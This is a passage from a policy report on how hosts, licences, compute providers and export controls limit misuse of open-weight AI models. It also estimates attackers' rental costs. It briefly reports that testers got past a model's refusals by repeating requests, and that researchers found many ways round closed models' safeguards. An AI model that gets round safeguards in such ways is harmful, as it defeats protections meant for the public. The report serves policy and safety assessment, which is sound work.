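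Filters check a request before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the customer. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of how AI agents respond to biology requests, counts blocks by a provider's filter separately from refusals by the model. The model never processes a request that the filter blocks, so a filter works even on a model with no trained refusals. Hosts don't have to build their own filters. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight filter that checks text and images against rules in plain language. A host could probably write a new rule for such a filter in an afternoon, although testing it would take longer.

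Filters also block honest requests, which can outnumber the harmful ones they stop. Suppose a host receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 90% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It would stop 90 harmful requests and about 10,000 honest ones. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that many users found that model's safeguards too broad. Filters are especially likely to block honest security work because defence looks like attack. When a commercial closed model refused to help Hugging Face fight off an attacker, the company turned to GLM-5.2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026).

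A host can start keeping logs almost immediately, but it can't recover requests it has already deleted. Logs matter because some misuse is visible only across many requests. In CAISI's exploit-building tests, one task could run to 300 turns, and a single turn may look like ordinary debugging. A filter can check each request as it passes, but investigating what a customer did last week requires stored records. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable for 30 days to study attempts to get round the safeguards, and admits that this has "real costs for us with customers". Businesses that handle confidential material seem the most likely to object.

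Hosts can also quickly change rate limits, which cap how much a customer can use in a given time. These limits hinder an attacker who wants to run hundreds of agents, but not one who wants a few answers. They also hinder companies with large, legitimate jobs.

Closing an account takes effect at once, but the user can open another or move to a different host. An honest customer whose account is closed by mistake may never learn why. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes a 2023 review of ten leading developers, only two of which gave users any justification when they enforced their policies.

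Identity checks take the longest to introduce. The host needs a way to collect and verify documents, and must then decide whether to check its existing customers. The checks burden everyone, including people who lack the right documents, but a host can reduce that burden by checking only customers who want the riskiest abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before they can use the companies' most capable models for security exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

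The host also decides which technical options customers get. SCRP capped conversations with GLM-5.2 at 300,000 tokens because of a software bug, and let users choose between two levels of reasoning or turn it off. A host could use the same settings to restrict long agent runs by customers it hasn't verified, though this would also limit honest developers who need them. The more a host lets customers change, the closer its service comes to self-hosting. Together AI sells shared access to standard models, fine-tuning, dedicated machines for customers' own models, and GPU clusters. A customer who finds the shared service too strict can apply to rent a cluster from the same company.

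### What current terms allow

A host's terms of service show which of these powers it has reserved. The table covers a developer's own service, a large cloud, two specialist inference companies and a router.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the terms of Z.ai's chat service and many others in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*. The cloud entry comes from AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. It applies to Anthropic's closed Claude models, so it shows how a cloud passes on a developer's rules, not what it asks of customers who use open-weight models. The Fireworks entry on storage relies on ConductAtlas' *Zero Data Retention for Open Model Prompts*, and the OpenRouter entry on banned uses relies on ConductAtlas' *Acceptable Use and Prohibited Conduct*. ConductAtlas publishes machine-written summaries of companies' policies, which an assessor should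 check against the originals. "Ask" marks a point to settle with the company.

| Host | Banned uses | Monitoring and storage | Who can use it | Customers' altered models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, the developer's own service (August to November 2026) | Automated access to the chat service; getting round its limits | Announced systems to screen requests and monitor GLM-5.3's work | Only selected security partners during GLM-5.3's first two weeks | Ask |
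| AWS, large cloud (terms for Claude) | Whatever Anthropic's usage policy bans | Anthropic's data agreement applies | Customers in countries and regions Anthropic supports | Ask |
| Together AI, specialist (19 May 2026) | Pornography, unlawful material, and conduct that "could constitute a criminal offense" | "May monitor" use; stores no prompts or outputs if the customer opts out of storage | People aged 13 or over who give billing details | Offers fine-tuning and machines for custom models |
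| Fireworks AI, specialist (10 July 2026) | Ask | Doesn't store open-model prompts or outputs by default | Ask | Offers fine-tuning and serves customised models |
| OpenRouter, router (last change detected 17 October 2026) | Scraping, spam, malicious code, harvesting personal information | Keeps activity logs; customers can choose hosts that store nothing | Ask | Ask |

Together AI's bans are broad enough to let it close almost any attacker's account, but they don't mention hacking or biological weapons, so they give customers and staff little guidance on where security testing ends and an attack begins. The company may suspend customers for breaching its terms or to prevent "a credible risk of harm", and it promises to make reasonable efforts to give written notice first.

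The word "may" in the monitoring clause allows Together AI to monitor but does not require it to. The clause is also compatible with the company's no-storage setting, since software can check a request and then delete it. But if a customer has turned storage off, staff who later become suspicious cannot read the earlier prompts.

Terms also change often. ConductAtlas counted six changes to OpenRouter's policies in twelve months and recorded a significant one at Fireworks in July 2026. Large customers may have a separate contract, such as OpenRouter's *Enterprise Access Agreement* (22 June 2026). An assessor should keep a dated copy of the terms and ask whether the host's biggest customers have the same terms.

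### Whether hosts use their powers

For two weeks, Z.ai let only its chosen security partners use GLM-5.3, which is the clearest recent case of a host restricting a large open-weight model. The restriction stopped being effective once the weights were public.

No host appears to have announced since then that it removed a large open-weight model, added a filter to one, or banned customers from one because of misuse. This is only weak evidence that hosts do nothing, because a company gains little from publicising the accounts it closes. Even leading developers say little about enforcement. In the review that Stanford CRFM describes, all ten published rules on use, but only three disclosed how they enforced them.

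How much this matters depends on how often the model itself refuses. The safety nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 in 2026 on offensive cyber tasks and on biology tasks that could serve both research and harm. The model refused none of them, The Next Web reports, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it. For tasks like these, a host of GLM-5.2 has to provide all the protection itself. The share of harmful requests that get an answer is:

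share answered = (1 − share the model refuses) × (1 − share of the rest the filter blocks)

If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and the host's filter blocks 80% of the rest, 2% of all harmful requests get an answer. If the model refuses none, 20% get an answer with the same filter and 100% without it.

This burden can vary widely between models. *BioTIER* (2026) measured how often 52 models correctly refused high-risk biology requests, and the rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A host that offers many models might therefore need a much stricter filter for some than for others.

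In CAISI's cyber tests, GLM-5.2 refused only openly malicious requests, which probably explains why SaferAI saw no refusals. Attackers may hide their intentions, so SaferAI's figure is the better guide to what a host's filter must handle.

Neither result shows what a customer of a particular host would experience. CAISI ran its own copy of the model and warns that hosted versions may give different results, especially in tests of safeguards. An assessor can measure the difference by sending the same requests to a host and to a private copy of the same weights. If the host refuses more often, it has probably added a filter or changed the model. The test needs repeating because services change. When *BioTIER* retested some models in July, only Claude Opus 4.8 had kept its score from May. The changes in the other models' scores could reflect new filters, updated models or chance.

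The assessor should also check how the host reacts when a customer keeps repeating a refused request. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, and the testers got past this by repeating the request a few times. A host that counts refusals could notice a customer doing the same and slow or close the account, but no host sees the attempts when the model runs on a private machine. Filters on closed models also fail. According to The Next Web, the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of ways to get round the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a company that controls access can respond by changing its filter for everyone who uses its service.

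### What weakens enforcement

A host that adds a strict filter loses out whenever it blocks an honest request, while much of the benefit goes to people who aren't its customers. Customers annoyed by the filter can often buy access to the same model elsewhere, and a determined attacker needs only one lenient host. Strict filters still stop people who give up after a refusal, so they have some value even if other hosts have no filters.

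Privacy promises also limit enforcement. Besides the hosts in the table, the British company Doubleword lets customers turn off storage for requests that need a quick answer. OpenRouter has a setting that sends a customer's requests only to hosts that don't store them. These options have good uses, such as protecting medical records or a company's unpublished code, but they also let an attacker choose the hosts least able to investigate later. A host can keep its promise and still filter requests as they arrive, so an assessor should ask whether it does and whether it records blocked attempts.

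Hosts also operate under different governments, with Together AI in San Francisco, Doubleword in London and Z.ai in Beijing, so no single regulator can impose the same rules on all of them. Graham Webster of Stanford told reporters that China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic cyber or biological misuse. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risk of closed models reportedly didn't cover open ones when The Next Web described it.

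Resellers make it harder to know who the customer is. When a request comes through a router, the host that runs the model may recognise only the router's account. The router knows its own customer but doesn't control the host. According to ConductAtlas' *Disclaimer of Responsibility for LLM Provider Handling of User Inputs*, OpenRouter's privacy policy says the company doesn't control how hosts handle prompts. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Agreement* makes customers responsible for reviewing each model's data terms. Enforcement works only if the host can report an abusive request to the router and the router acts on it. An assessor should ask both companies whether they have this arrangement.

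Some people reach hosted models without an account of their own. Hou and colleagues found 513 public software projects that take free access meant for a company's own app or website and offer it to other programs. The projects drew on 64 AI services. DeepSeek's website was one of the most common sources, used by 105 projects. Developers created 93% of the projects in 2026, including 253 between August and October. This growth happened even though 58 of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could obtain explicitly banned at least one of the practices involved.

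The number of projects is a poor measure of how many people use them. Half had at most one "star", which users of the code-sharing site GitHub give to projects they like, while ten projects had 89% of all the stars. Many were also short-lived. Of 199 projects that the researchers could follow for three full months after the month of creation, 110 had no further code changes in those months. Hou and colleagues didn't measure how much of the use was harmful, and most of it may be people avoiding a bill. The effect on enforcement is the same either way, because the host sees one account or an anonymous visitor where there may be many users, and a ban doesn't reveal who they were.

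The study left out paid accounts, but abuse of those also begins at registration. Hou and colleagues cite an analysis in which the payments company Stripe suspected that 7.4% of sign-ups at AI companies came from people opening multiple accounts. Attackers can also use stolen accounts, which weakens even a careful identity check because the host has verified the original owner rather than the attacker.

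### Whether a licence can bind hosts

A developer might try to make up for uneven enforcement by writing safety conditions into the model's licence. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which has no such conditions and lets anyone use, change and sell copies as long as they keep the copyright notice. The licence therefore doesn't require hosts of GLM-5.3 to run filters, keep logs or check users' identities, and Z.ai can't add these duties later to copies already released under it.

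Developers of closed models have much more influence over the companies that resell them. A customer who uses Claude through AWS must follow Anthropic's usage policy and its list of supported regions. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, says it doesn't store customers' inputs to or outputs from other companies' models, but customers who use Claude Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 must accept 30 days' storage for safety reviews. Anthropic can insist on this because a cloud company that refuses would lose access to the model. GLM-5.3's developer can't withdraw access from a host that already has the weights.

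Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a new licence of its own. A custom licence can impose more conditions on hosts than MIT does, but those conditions need not concern safety. Moonshot's licence for the earlier Kimi K2 added one condition to the MIT text, requiring products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. A large host could meet that condition without checking any requests. An assessor should check whether Kimi K3's licence requires hosts to prevent misuse or to sign an agreement with Moonshot before selling access. Such an agreement could give Moonshot some of the influence that Anthropic has over cloud companies, if it included safety rules and Moonshot enforced them.

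Hosts can pass licence conditions on to their customers. Together AI's terms make customers responsible for following a model's licence and give that licence priority if it conflicts with the company's own rules. If the licence bans harmful use, that ban would also apply to those customers. But the prospect of breaching a contract will not deter someone planning a crime, so the condition helps mainly by giving an identifiable host a reason to act. The developer would still have to find out about a breach and be willing to enforce its rights, possibly in another country.

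### The June 2026 shut-off

Access to a hosted model can end quickly. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government export control directive to suspend access to two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer. In its statement, the company described a product that had reached hundreds of millions of people.

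The order didn't require Anthropic to cut off Americans. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the company did so because it couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time. An email address and a payment card don't establish citizenship, so Anthropic had to exclude everyone to be sure of excluding every foreign national.

Anthropic disputed the reason for the order. It understood that the government was worried about a way round Fable's safeguards, but argued that the technique was narrow and had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Officials had allowed a limited return of the Mythos models by the end of June, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the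 law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish users' nationality.

Such controls would let a host obey a similar order without shutting out everyone else, but they would do less against misuse, because a passport doesn't show what someone plans to do with a model. The host would still have to examine requests to learn which customers are dangerous. Verified identity helps mainly after a host has detected abuse, because it makes a ban harder to evade and gives investigators a name.

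The shut-off worked because Anthropic controlled access to both models. To do the same to GLM-5.3, the government would have to find and instruct every American host that offers it. Z.ai's service in China and hosts in other countries could continue, and people who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

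## Rented hardware and checks on who rents it

People who have downloaded the weights can run the model without using a host or buying a server, because compute providers rent out GPUs by the hour. Renting costs several hundred dollars a day, while buying a server costs several hundred thousand dollars, so it matters what compute providers ask customers before renting to them.

### What a day and a week cost

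Spheron's *Kimi-K3 GPU Requirements* lists a node of eight B200s, from $41.76 an hour, as the cheapest way to run Kimi K3 at 4 bits. That comes to $1,002 a day or $7,016 a week. The hourly price is a spot rate, so the company can take the machine back during the rental.

That node is slightly too small for the released weight files, so a renter would have to compress the model further or rent a second node, which doubles the price.

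The table gives the cost of set-ups that can hold each model. For H200s it uses $2 to $4 per GPU per hour, the rates behind Anthropic's and Lambert's estimates. For B200s it uses Spheron's spot rate.

| Model and rented machine | Per hour | Per day | Per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 on 8 H200s | $16 to $32 | $384 to $768 | $2,688 to $5,376 |
| GLM-5.3 on 8 B200s | $42 | $1,002 | $7,016 |
| Kimi K3 on 16 H200s | $32 to $64 | $768 to $1,536 | $5,376 to $10,752 |
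| Kimi K3 on 16 B200s | $84 | $2,004 | $14,031 |

A single node of eight B300s also holds Kimi K3 and probably costs more to rent than eight B200s but less than sixteen, though an assessor should get a quote. Vast.ai, another rental company, offers such nodes with templates that start the model, so the renter needs less skill as well as less money.

Many uses don't take a whole day. Spheron bills by the minute and advertises that a machine is ready in under two minutes. Downloading Kimi K3 over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 21 minutes, and renting sixteen B200s for that time would cost $29. A four-hour session, including the download, would cost about $334.

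Reliable figures on what attackers spend are hard to find, so the budgets below are illustrative. The table shows what each would buy at the lowest prices above.

| Budget | GLM-5.3 at $16 an hour | Kimi K3 at $32 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist with $500 | 31 hours | 16 hours |
| Criminal group with $50,000 | 130 days | 65 days |
| State with $10 million | 71 copies running for a year | 36 copies running for a year |

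At twice the price, each budget lasts half as long. The hobbyist can ask many questions in 31 hours but can't keep an agent working for months. The criminal group can keep an agent working that long, and could also run several copies for a few weeks. The rental price hardly matters to a state. Cost limits how long a casual user can run one of these models, but it doesn't prevent a short session.

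### What a compute provider can see

A compute provider has to know how many GPUs a customer uses, of what type and for how long, because it charges for them. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, note that the provider usually also knows how the customer wanted the GPUs connected. Privacy and confidentiality terms generally prevent the provider from looking at what the customer does with them. Some providers also sell "confidential computing", which is designed to make it technically impossible for them to read the customer's data.

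*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) notes that providers generally say they don't monitor customers' work, although they have the technical ability to. To start monitoring, a provider would need to change its terms and would probably lose customers who handle confidential material.

When someone rents eight H200s to run GLM-5.3, the provider therefore sees an account, a payment method, an IP address and eight busy GPUs. A hospital testing a private assistant would look much the same. If the customer starts the model from a ready-made template, the provider could also learn which model is running, but not what the customer asks it.

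Egan and Heim suggest that patterns in network traffic might one day help distinguish training from inference. This could reveal that a customer was retraining a model, but it would not distinguish a fraudster's use of a chatbot from an accountant's, because both are inference.

Resale can hide even the customer's name from the company that owns the machines. Spheron, for example, gathers prices from five or more data-centre partners, so the owner may know only the reseller. If customers' identities are to be checked, the reseller has to do it when they open an account or pass their details to the owner.

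### Proposals to verify renters' identities

Egan and Heim want compute providers to check their largest customers the way banks do. A provider would verify a company's registration, its directors and the people who own or control it. It would ask what the computing was for, keep records and report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. It would also monitor each customer's total use and could set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold.

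They propose setting that threshold at about the computing used to train models such as GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. In 2023 this would have covered only a handful of models. The scheme would not cover inference. They acknowledge that smaller models can help with cyber attacks or biochemical weapons, but argue that monitoring the computing behind every model would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful.

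*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which also focuses on frontier AI, considers whether it is technically feasible for providers to keep records, verify identities, classify workloads (work out what kind of job a customer is running) and account for the computing each customer uses. Only records and identity checks would help much with a single rented node. The accounts would show only a small amount of computing, and correctly classifying the job as inference would not reveal its purpose.

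The US Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal comes closer to covering small renters. The proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would require American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of their foreign customers. They would also have to ensure that foreign resellers ran identification programmes, according to *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, a summary by the law firm Crowell. A separate duty to report certain transactions would apply to large AI models that could be used for malicious cyber activity.

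The proposal requires identity checks for foreign customers, whatever the size of the order. A foreigner who rented eight H200s for an afternoon would have to prove their identity. An American renting the same machine would not, although the provider would need some way to tell the two apart. The focus on foreign customers suits the proposal's stated purpose, since the department's announcement, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), presents it as a measure against foreign cyber attacks.

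The Commerce Department does not appear to have finished the rule. The AGORA database of AI policy lists its *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as proposed and not enacted, though that entry relies on a text collected in March 2025. Two executive orders were behind the rule. President Trump revoked the October 2023 order on AI in January 2025, but the identity checks come from an order he signed in January 2021. In May 2026 Tan still described the cloud as a largely unregulated channel. An assessor should therefore assume that American compute providers have no general duty to verify who rents a node, and check the Federal Register before relying on that.

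### Export controls in late 2026

The newer measures come mostly from export control, which restricts what American companies may supply to certain countries and customers. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a developer has published a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Rented GPUs are a plausible chokepoint, but a rule on renting them would restrict someone running a released model only if it covered orders as small as one or two nodes.

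The Commerce Department's latest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, applies to much larger rentals. For years the department had held that renting out computing power was not an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces that position to a 2009 opinion and explains that the new rule narrows it. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

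Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800. The comparison with a released model's needs is then simple:

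- The threshold equals about 758 H200s, or 95 nodes.
- GLM-5.3 on eight H200s reaches about 1% of it.
- Kimi K3 on sixteen H200s reaches about 2%.

The rule seems to count everything that a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides to companies from these countries. A small Chinese customer could therefore fall under it at a site that also serves large customers from these countries, but a criminal group based elsewhere would not.

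None of this is a flaw in the rule as export policy. The department announced it in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) as a way to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get round chip restrictions. Tan describes a case of this kind, in which the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, enough to fill nearly 290 nodes, through a data centre in Indonesia.

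An earlier export rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, deals more directly with individual users. Applicants for certain chip-export licences must show that the company receiving the chips will run "rigorous" know-your-customer checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. They must also list remote users from eight places, including China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. These requirements could catch a barred customer who wants only one node, but only if the chips were exported under such a licence.

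The Remote Access Security Act, one of two bills that would add to these rules, would redefine exports to include remote access to computing power, even in data centres inside the United States. Commerce could then require providers to check their customers, with civil and criminal penalties for those that didn't. Tan reports that the bill had passed the House by May 2026, and that an earlier version had stalled in the Senate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) also predicts that the bill would require more know-your-customer checks. Commerce's regulations would determine whether those checks covered small renters. Tan suggests starting with known restricted companies and auditing customers above a computing threshold, which would again leave out most people renting one node.

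The second bill is the Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that it would let cloud companies report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department. A provider that doesn't look at its customers' work would rarely have anything to report about a single node, unless a victim or the police contacted it first.

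The table sets each measure against the case that matters for a released model.

| Measure | Would it cover someone who rents one node? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme | Not with full checks | Proposal from 2023 |
| Customer-identification rule | Yes, if the customer is foreign | Proposed in January 2024, apparently never finished |
| Chip-export rule | Only on certain exported chips | Published in January 2026 |
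| Remote Access Security Act | Depends on later regulations | Had passed the House by May 2026 |
| Cloud Security Act | Only if the provider suspects misuse | Introduced in June 2026 |
| Remote-access rule | Rarely | In force since 19 November 2026 |

### Why a threshold for training misses people who run a model

Egan and Heim chose a high threshold because training a frontier model takes vastly more computing than most other work. They expected most customers to fall far above or far below the threshold, so a regulator could set it between the two groups and disturb very few honest businesses.

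No such gap exists for people who run a released model. The attacker with one node is in the lower group, along with start-ups, universities and companies that want a private chatbot. Training GPT-4 cost $50 million, which would rent a node for GLM-5.3 for more than 350 years at $384 a day.

Large orders are also easier for providers to check. A customer who wants thousands of GPUs usually has to request them in advance and negotiate with a sales team, and the provider wants to be sure it will get paid. A customer who wants one node can often get it on demand, and even a one-day check would remove that immediate access.

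People can also evade a threshold by splitting their activity into smaller parts. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and some customers split their deposits to avoid this, which Congress later made a crime. Egan and Heim worry that developers might likewise split a large training run between providers, but someone who wants to run one copy of GLM-5.3 would not need to split anything.

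Combining the full scheme with the 2021 executive order, as their paper suggests, would fit the smaller case better. All customers would get light checks, and only the largest would get a full investigation. The light checks matter more for misuse of released models.

### How many customers a one-node threshold would cover

A regulator could instead require an identity check from anyone who rents at least one node of data-centre GPUs. To estimate how many customers that would cover, an assessor can start from the number of GPUs in small rentals:

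customers per year = (GPUs in small rentals ÷ GPUs per rental) × (12 ÷ months each customer stays)

Compute providers generally don't publish these numbers, so the inputs below are guesses. For a sense of scale, Tan reports that Tencent arranged access to 15,000 B200s in one deal with a Japanese provider.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs rented in lots of one to four nodes | 50,000 | 200,000 | 500,000 |
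| Rentals at any one time, at 16 GPUs each | 3,125 | 12,500 | 31,250 |
| Months each customer stays in a year | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Customers in a year | 6,250 | 75,000 | 375,000 |

The result is very uncertain, but even the low estimate of customers is more than a thousand times the handful of models that Egan and Heim's threshold would have covered. Banks and telephone companies verify far more people, so the number alone doesn't make such a rule impractical. But there are too many customers to investigate each one's business in depth. If 100 of the 75,000 customers in the middle estimate intended serious harm, they would be one in 750, and most would presumably give an ordinary reason for wanting the GPUs.

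A threshold of eight GPUs would also miss anyone willing to accept slower output by using fewer. Zheng and colleagues ran GLM-5.2 on two B200s plus ordinary memory. Lowering the threshold to two GPUs would cover that case, but it would also apply to many more customers whose work doesn't involve large models.

### Objections to checking small customers

Some honest customers rent GPUs for privacy. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* counts this privacy among the benefits of open weights, since people who can run a model in any capable data centre can choose whom to trust with their data. Identity checks don't require anyone to read prompts, and Egan and Heim designed their scheme to work from customer records and billing data. But the checks require many more companies to keep identity documents, which thieves can steal. Regulators may also want more information later, because verifying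 a customer's name reveals little about what the customer is doing.

Asking customers to declare their purpose is less intrusive. *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from the industry group i2Coalition, asked the Commerce Department to let providers rely on customers' own certifications about AI models. The request is reasonable because providers can't see the models, but an attacker can lie. If the lie is discovered, the false certification still gives the provider a clear reason to close the account.

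The cost of checks would fall hardest on small orders and small providers. If verifying a customer costs $100, that is about 0.2% of the price of sixteen GPUs for two months at $2 an hour each, but 26% of the price of one node for one day. A large cloud company can spread the cost of software and staff over many customers, but a small one can't. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022. Checks on GPU rentals would cost far less because they would involve many fewer customers, but the banks' experience is a reason to ask what each duty would achieve before adding it.

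The government would have to pay for enforcement too. Tan notes that the agency responsible for export controls already struggles to oversee hardware shipments. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reporting rose sharply. A rule for compute providers might have as little effect until one of them was fined.

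Customers can also rent hardware abroad. Egan and Heim accept that if the United States acted alone, those who especially valued privacy might move to countries with looser rules. This is a bigger problem for small rentals than for large training runs. Few places have thousands of connected GPUs available, but a single node of H200s could be in almost any country, and an attacker needs only one provider that doesn't check its customers. Tan adds that strict American rules could encourage foreign data centres to buy Chinese chips, although a shortage of those chips limits this for now.

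Allies could reduce the problem by adopting the same checks. Egan and Heim point to the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to coordinate rules against money laundering. It lists countries with weak safeguards, and its members then scrutinize customers from those countries more closely. A similar body for computing could start with the United States, Europe and Japan, and use access to American chips as leverage over other countries. A determined attacker could still rent from providers outside the group, probably at a higher price or with less reliable service.

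The hardest objection to answer is that customers can use false identities. Tan warns that they can hide their owners behind shell companies and their location behind private networks. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, notes that rules naming particular companies or countries stay fixed while corporate structures change. It recommends requiring companies to disclose their owners throughout the chain of subsidiaries and resellers. Egan and Heim hoped that a US rule requiring companies to report their owners from January 2024 would help, but the Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025.

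Identity checks are still likely to deter some casual misuse, because a false identity takes effort to obtain. A hobbyist who wants to try an altered copy of GLM-5.3 for an evening may be willing to enter a card number but not to get forged documents. The checks would do less against an organised group that already uses front companies, and almost nothing against a state.

Records can help even when a check fails to stop an attacker. If investigators trace an attack to a rented server, the provider can give them the account's name, payments and connection times. A false name may still lead to a real bank account, or to other servers rented under the same name. The provider can also switch off the machine at once, which nobody can do to a server in the attacker's own building. Tan makes a similar argument about Chinese companies, whose use of American clouds may let US intelligence agencies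 see what they are developing. If checks were so strict that attackers moved to providers that kept no records, investigators would lose that advantage. This is a reason to begin with a simple identity check and good record-keeping.

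## Estimating how long the barrier lasts

The hardware, prices and rental rules described so far are those of late 2026. The largest open-weight models keep getting bigger, which should make the best of them harder to run. But developers also keep producing smaller models that can do what once took a large one. Once a smaller model is good enough for a particular harm, that harm no longer depends on expensive hardware, however big the newest models are.

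### How much the largest models have grown

The largest leading open-weight model had 405 billion parameters in July 2024 (Llama 3.1) and 2.8 trillion in July 2026 (Kimi K3). That is nearly a sevenfold increase in two years, or about 2.6-fold per year.

The hardware needed to run them grew much less. Kimi K3's files take up less than twice as much memory as Llama's, because Moonshot stored most of the parameters at 4 bits. GPUs also gained memory, so Kimi K3 needs one B300 node, while Llama needed two H100 nodes, although a B300 node probably costs more than an H100 node.

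Open-weight models may not keep getting larger. Moonshot improved Kimi K3.1 Pro by training it more and left its size at 2.8 trillion parameters. An assessor shouldn't assume that next year's best open-weight model will be harder to run than this year's.

### Why the same ability needs fewer parameters

GPQA Diamond is a test of difficult multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4 scored 31% on it in June 2023, and Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, an outside estimate because OpenAI never published the number. Ten months later, Microsoft's Phi 3 Medium scored 33% with 14 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many. Random guessing would score 25%, so both results are weak, but the same thing happened at higher scores. OpenAI's o1 scored 75% in December 2024, and LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% seven months later.

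One reason is that developers train small models on more and better data. In 2022, the Chinchilla study worked out how much text a model of a given size should be trained on to make the best use of a fixed amount of computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training data to active parameters has grown 3.1-fold per year since 2022, and by August 2025 recent models were trained on 20 times as much data per parameter as the Chinchilla rule suggests. This makes training less efficient, but the resulting model needs less memory to run.

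Longer post-training, the practice a model gets after it has learned from general text, can also make a model more capable without changing the hardware needed to run it. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 this way, entirely by giving GLM-5.2 more post-training, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes. The company used AI agents to build many simulated workspaces in which the model attempted long tasks, and another agent graded the attempts. In Z.ai's tests, the score on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on known software flaws, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to develop attack code had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

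Developers can also train a small model on the output of a large one, which is called distillation. Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA Diamond in September 2024. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a Qwen model of the same size that it had trained on answers from R1, which is about 20 times larger, and this version scored 62%. Part of the gain probably came from the model learning to write out its reasoning before answering. Releasing a large open-weight model can therefore shorten how long its own hardware barrier lasts, because anyone who can run it or pay a host to run it can train a smaller model on its answers.

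Prices have followed a similar trend. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year for frontier models. Cheaper hardware and competition between companies contributed to that fall, so the number of parameters needed probably fell more slowly than the price.

### A study of 5,000 models

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a preprint from the research organisation RAND, gives the most direct estimate of how fast the required size is falling. Puri downloaded test results for more than 5,000 open models from a Hugging Face leaderboard and averaged each model's scores on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. For each date, Puri took all the models above a given average score and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. For an average score of 35%, that size fell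 about tenfold in a year. Puri describes the fall as more than tenfold in the abstract and "as much as 10X" in the conclusion.

This rate may not hold for the best models of 2026. The highest score on the leaderboard was 52%, so 35% was a modest level even then. Puri published the preprint in January 2026 but last visited many of its web sources in May 2025, so the year it covers probably ended around then. The measured size also depends on what people upload. If hobbyists add hundreds of slightly altered small models that score above 35%, it falls even though the smallest capable model is no smaller.

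Puri then estimated the computing that four kinds of harmful campaign would need, and based the size of each on a real case:

- The phishing campaign imitated a 2015 fraud that cost the company Ubiquiti more than $46 million. A model wrote about ten emails to each of 1,000 employees.
- The disinformation campaign matched a network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets around the Brexit referendum.
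- The voice-cloning fraud needed a system that could understand a victim's speech, write a reply and speak it in a cloned voice within one or two seconds.
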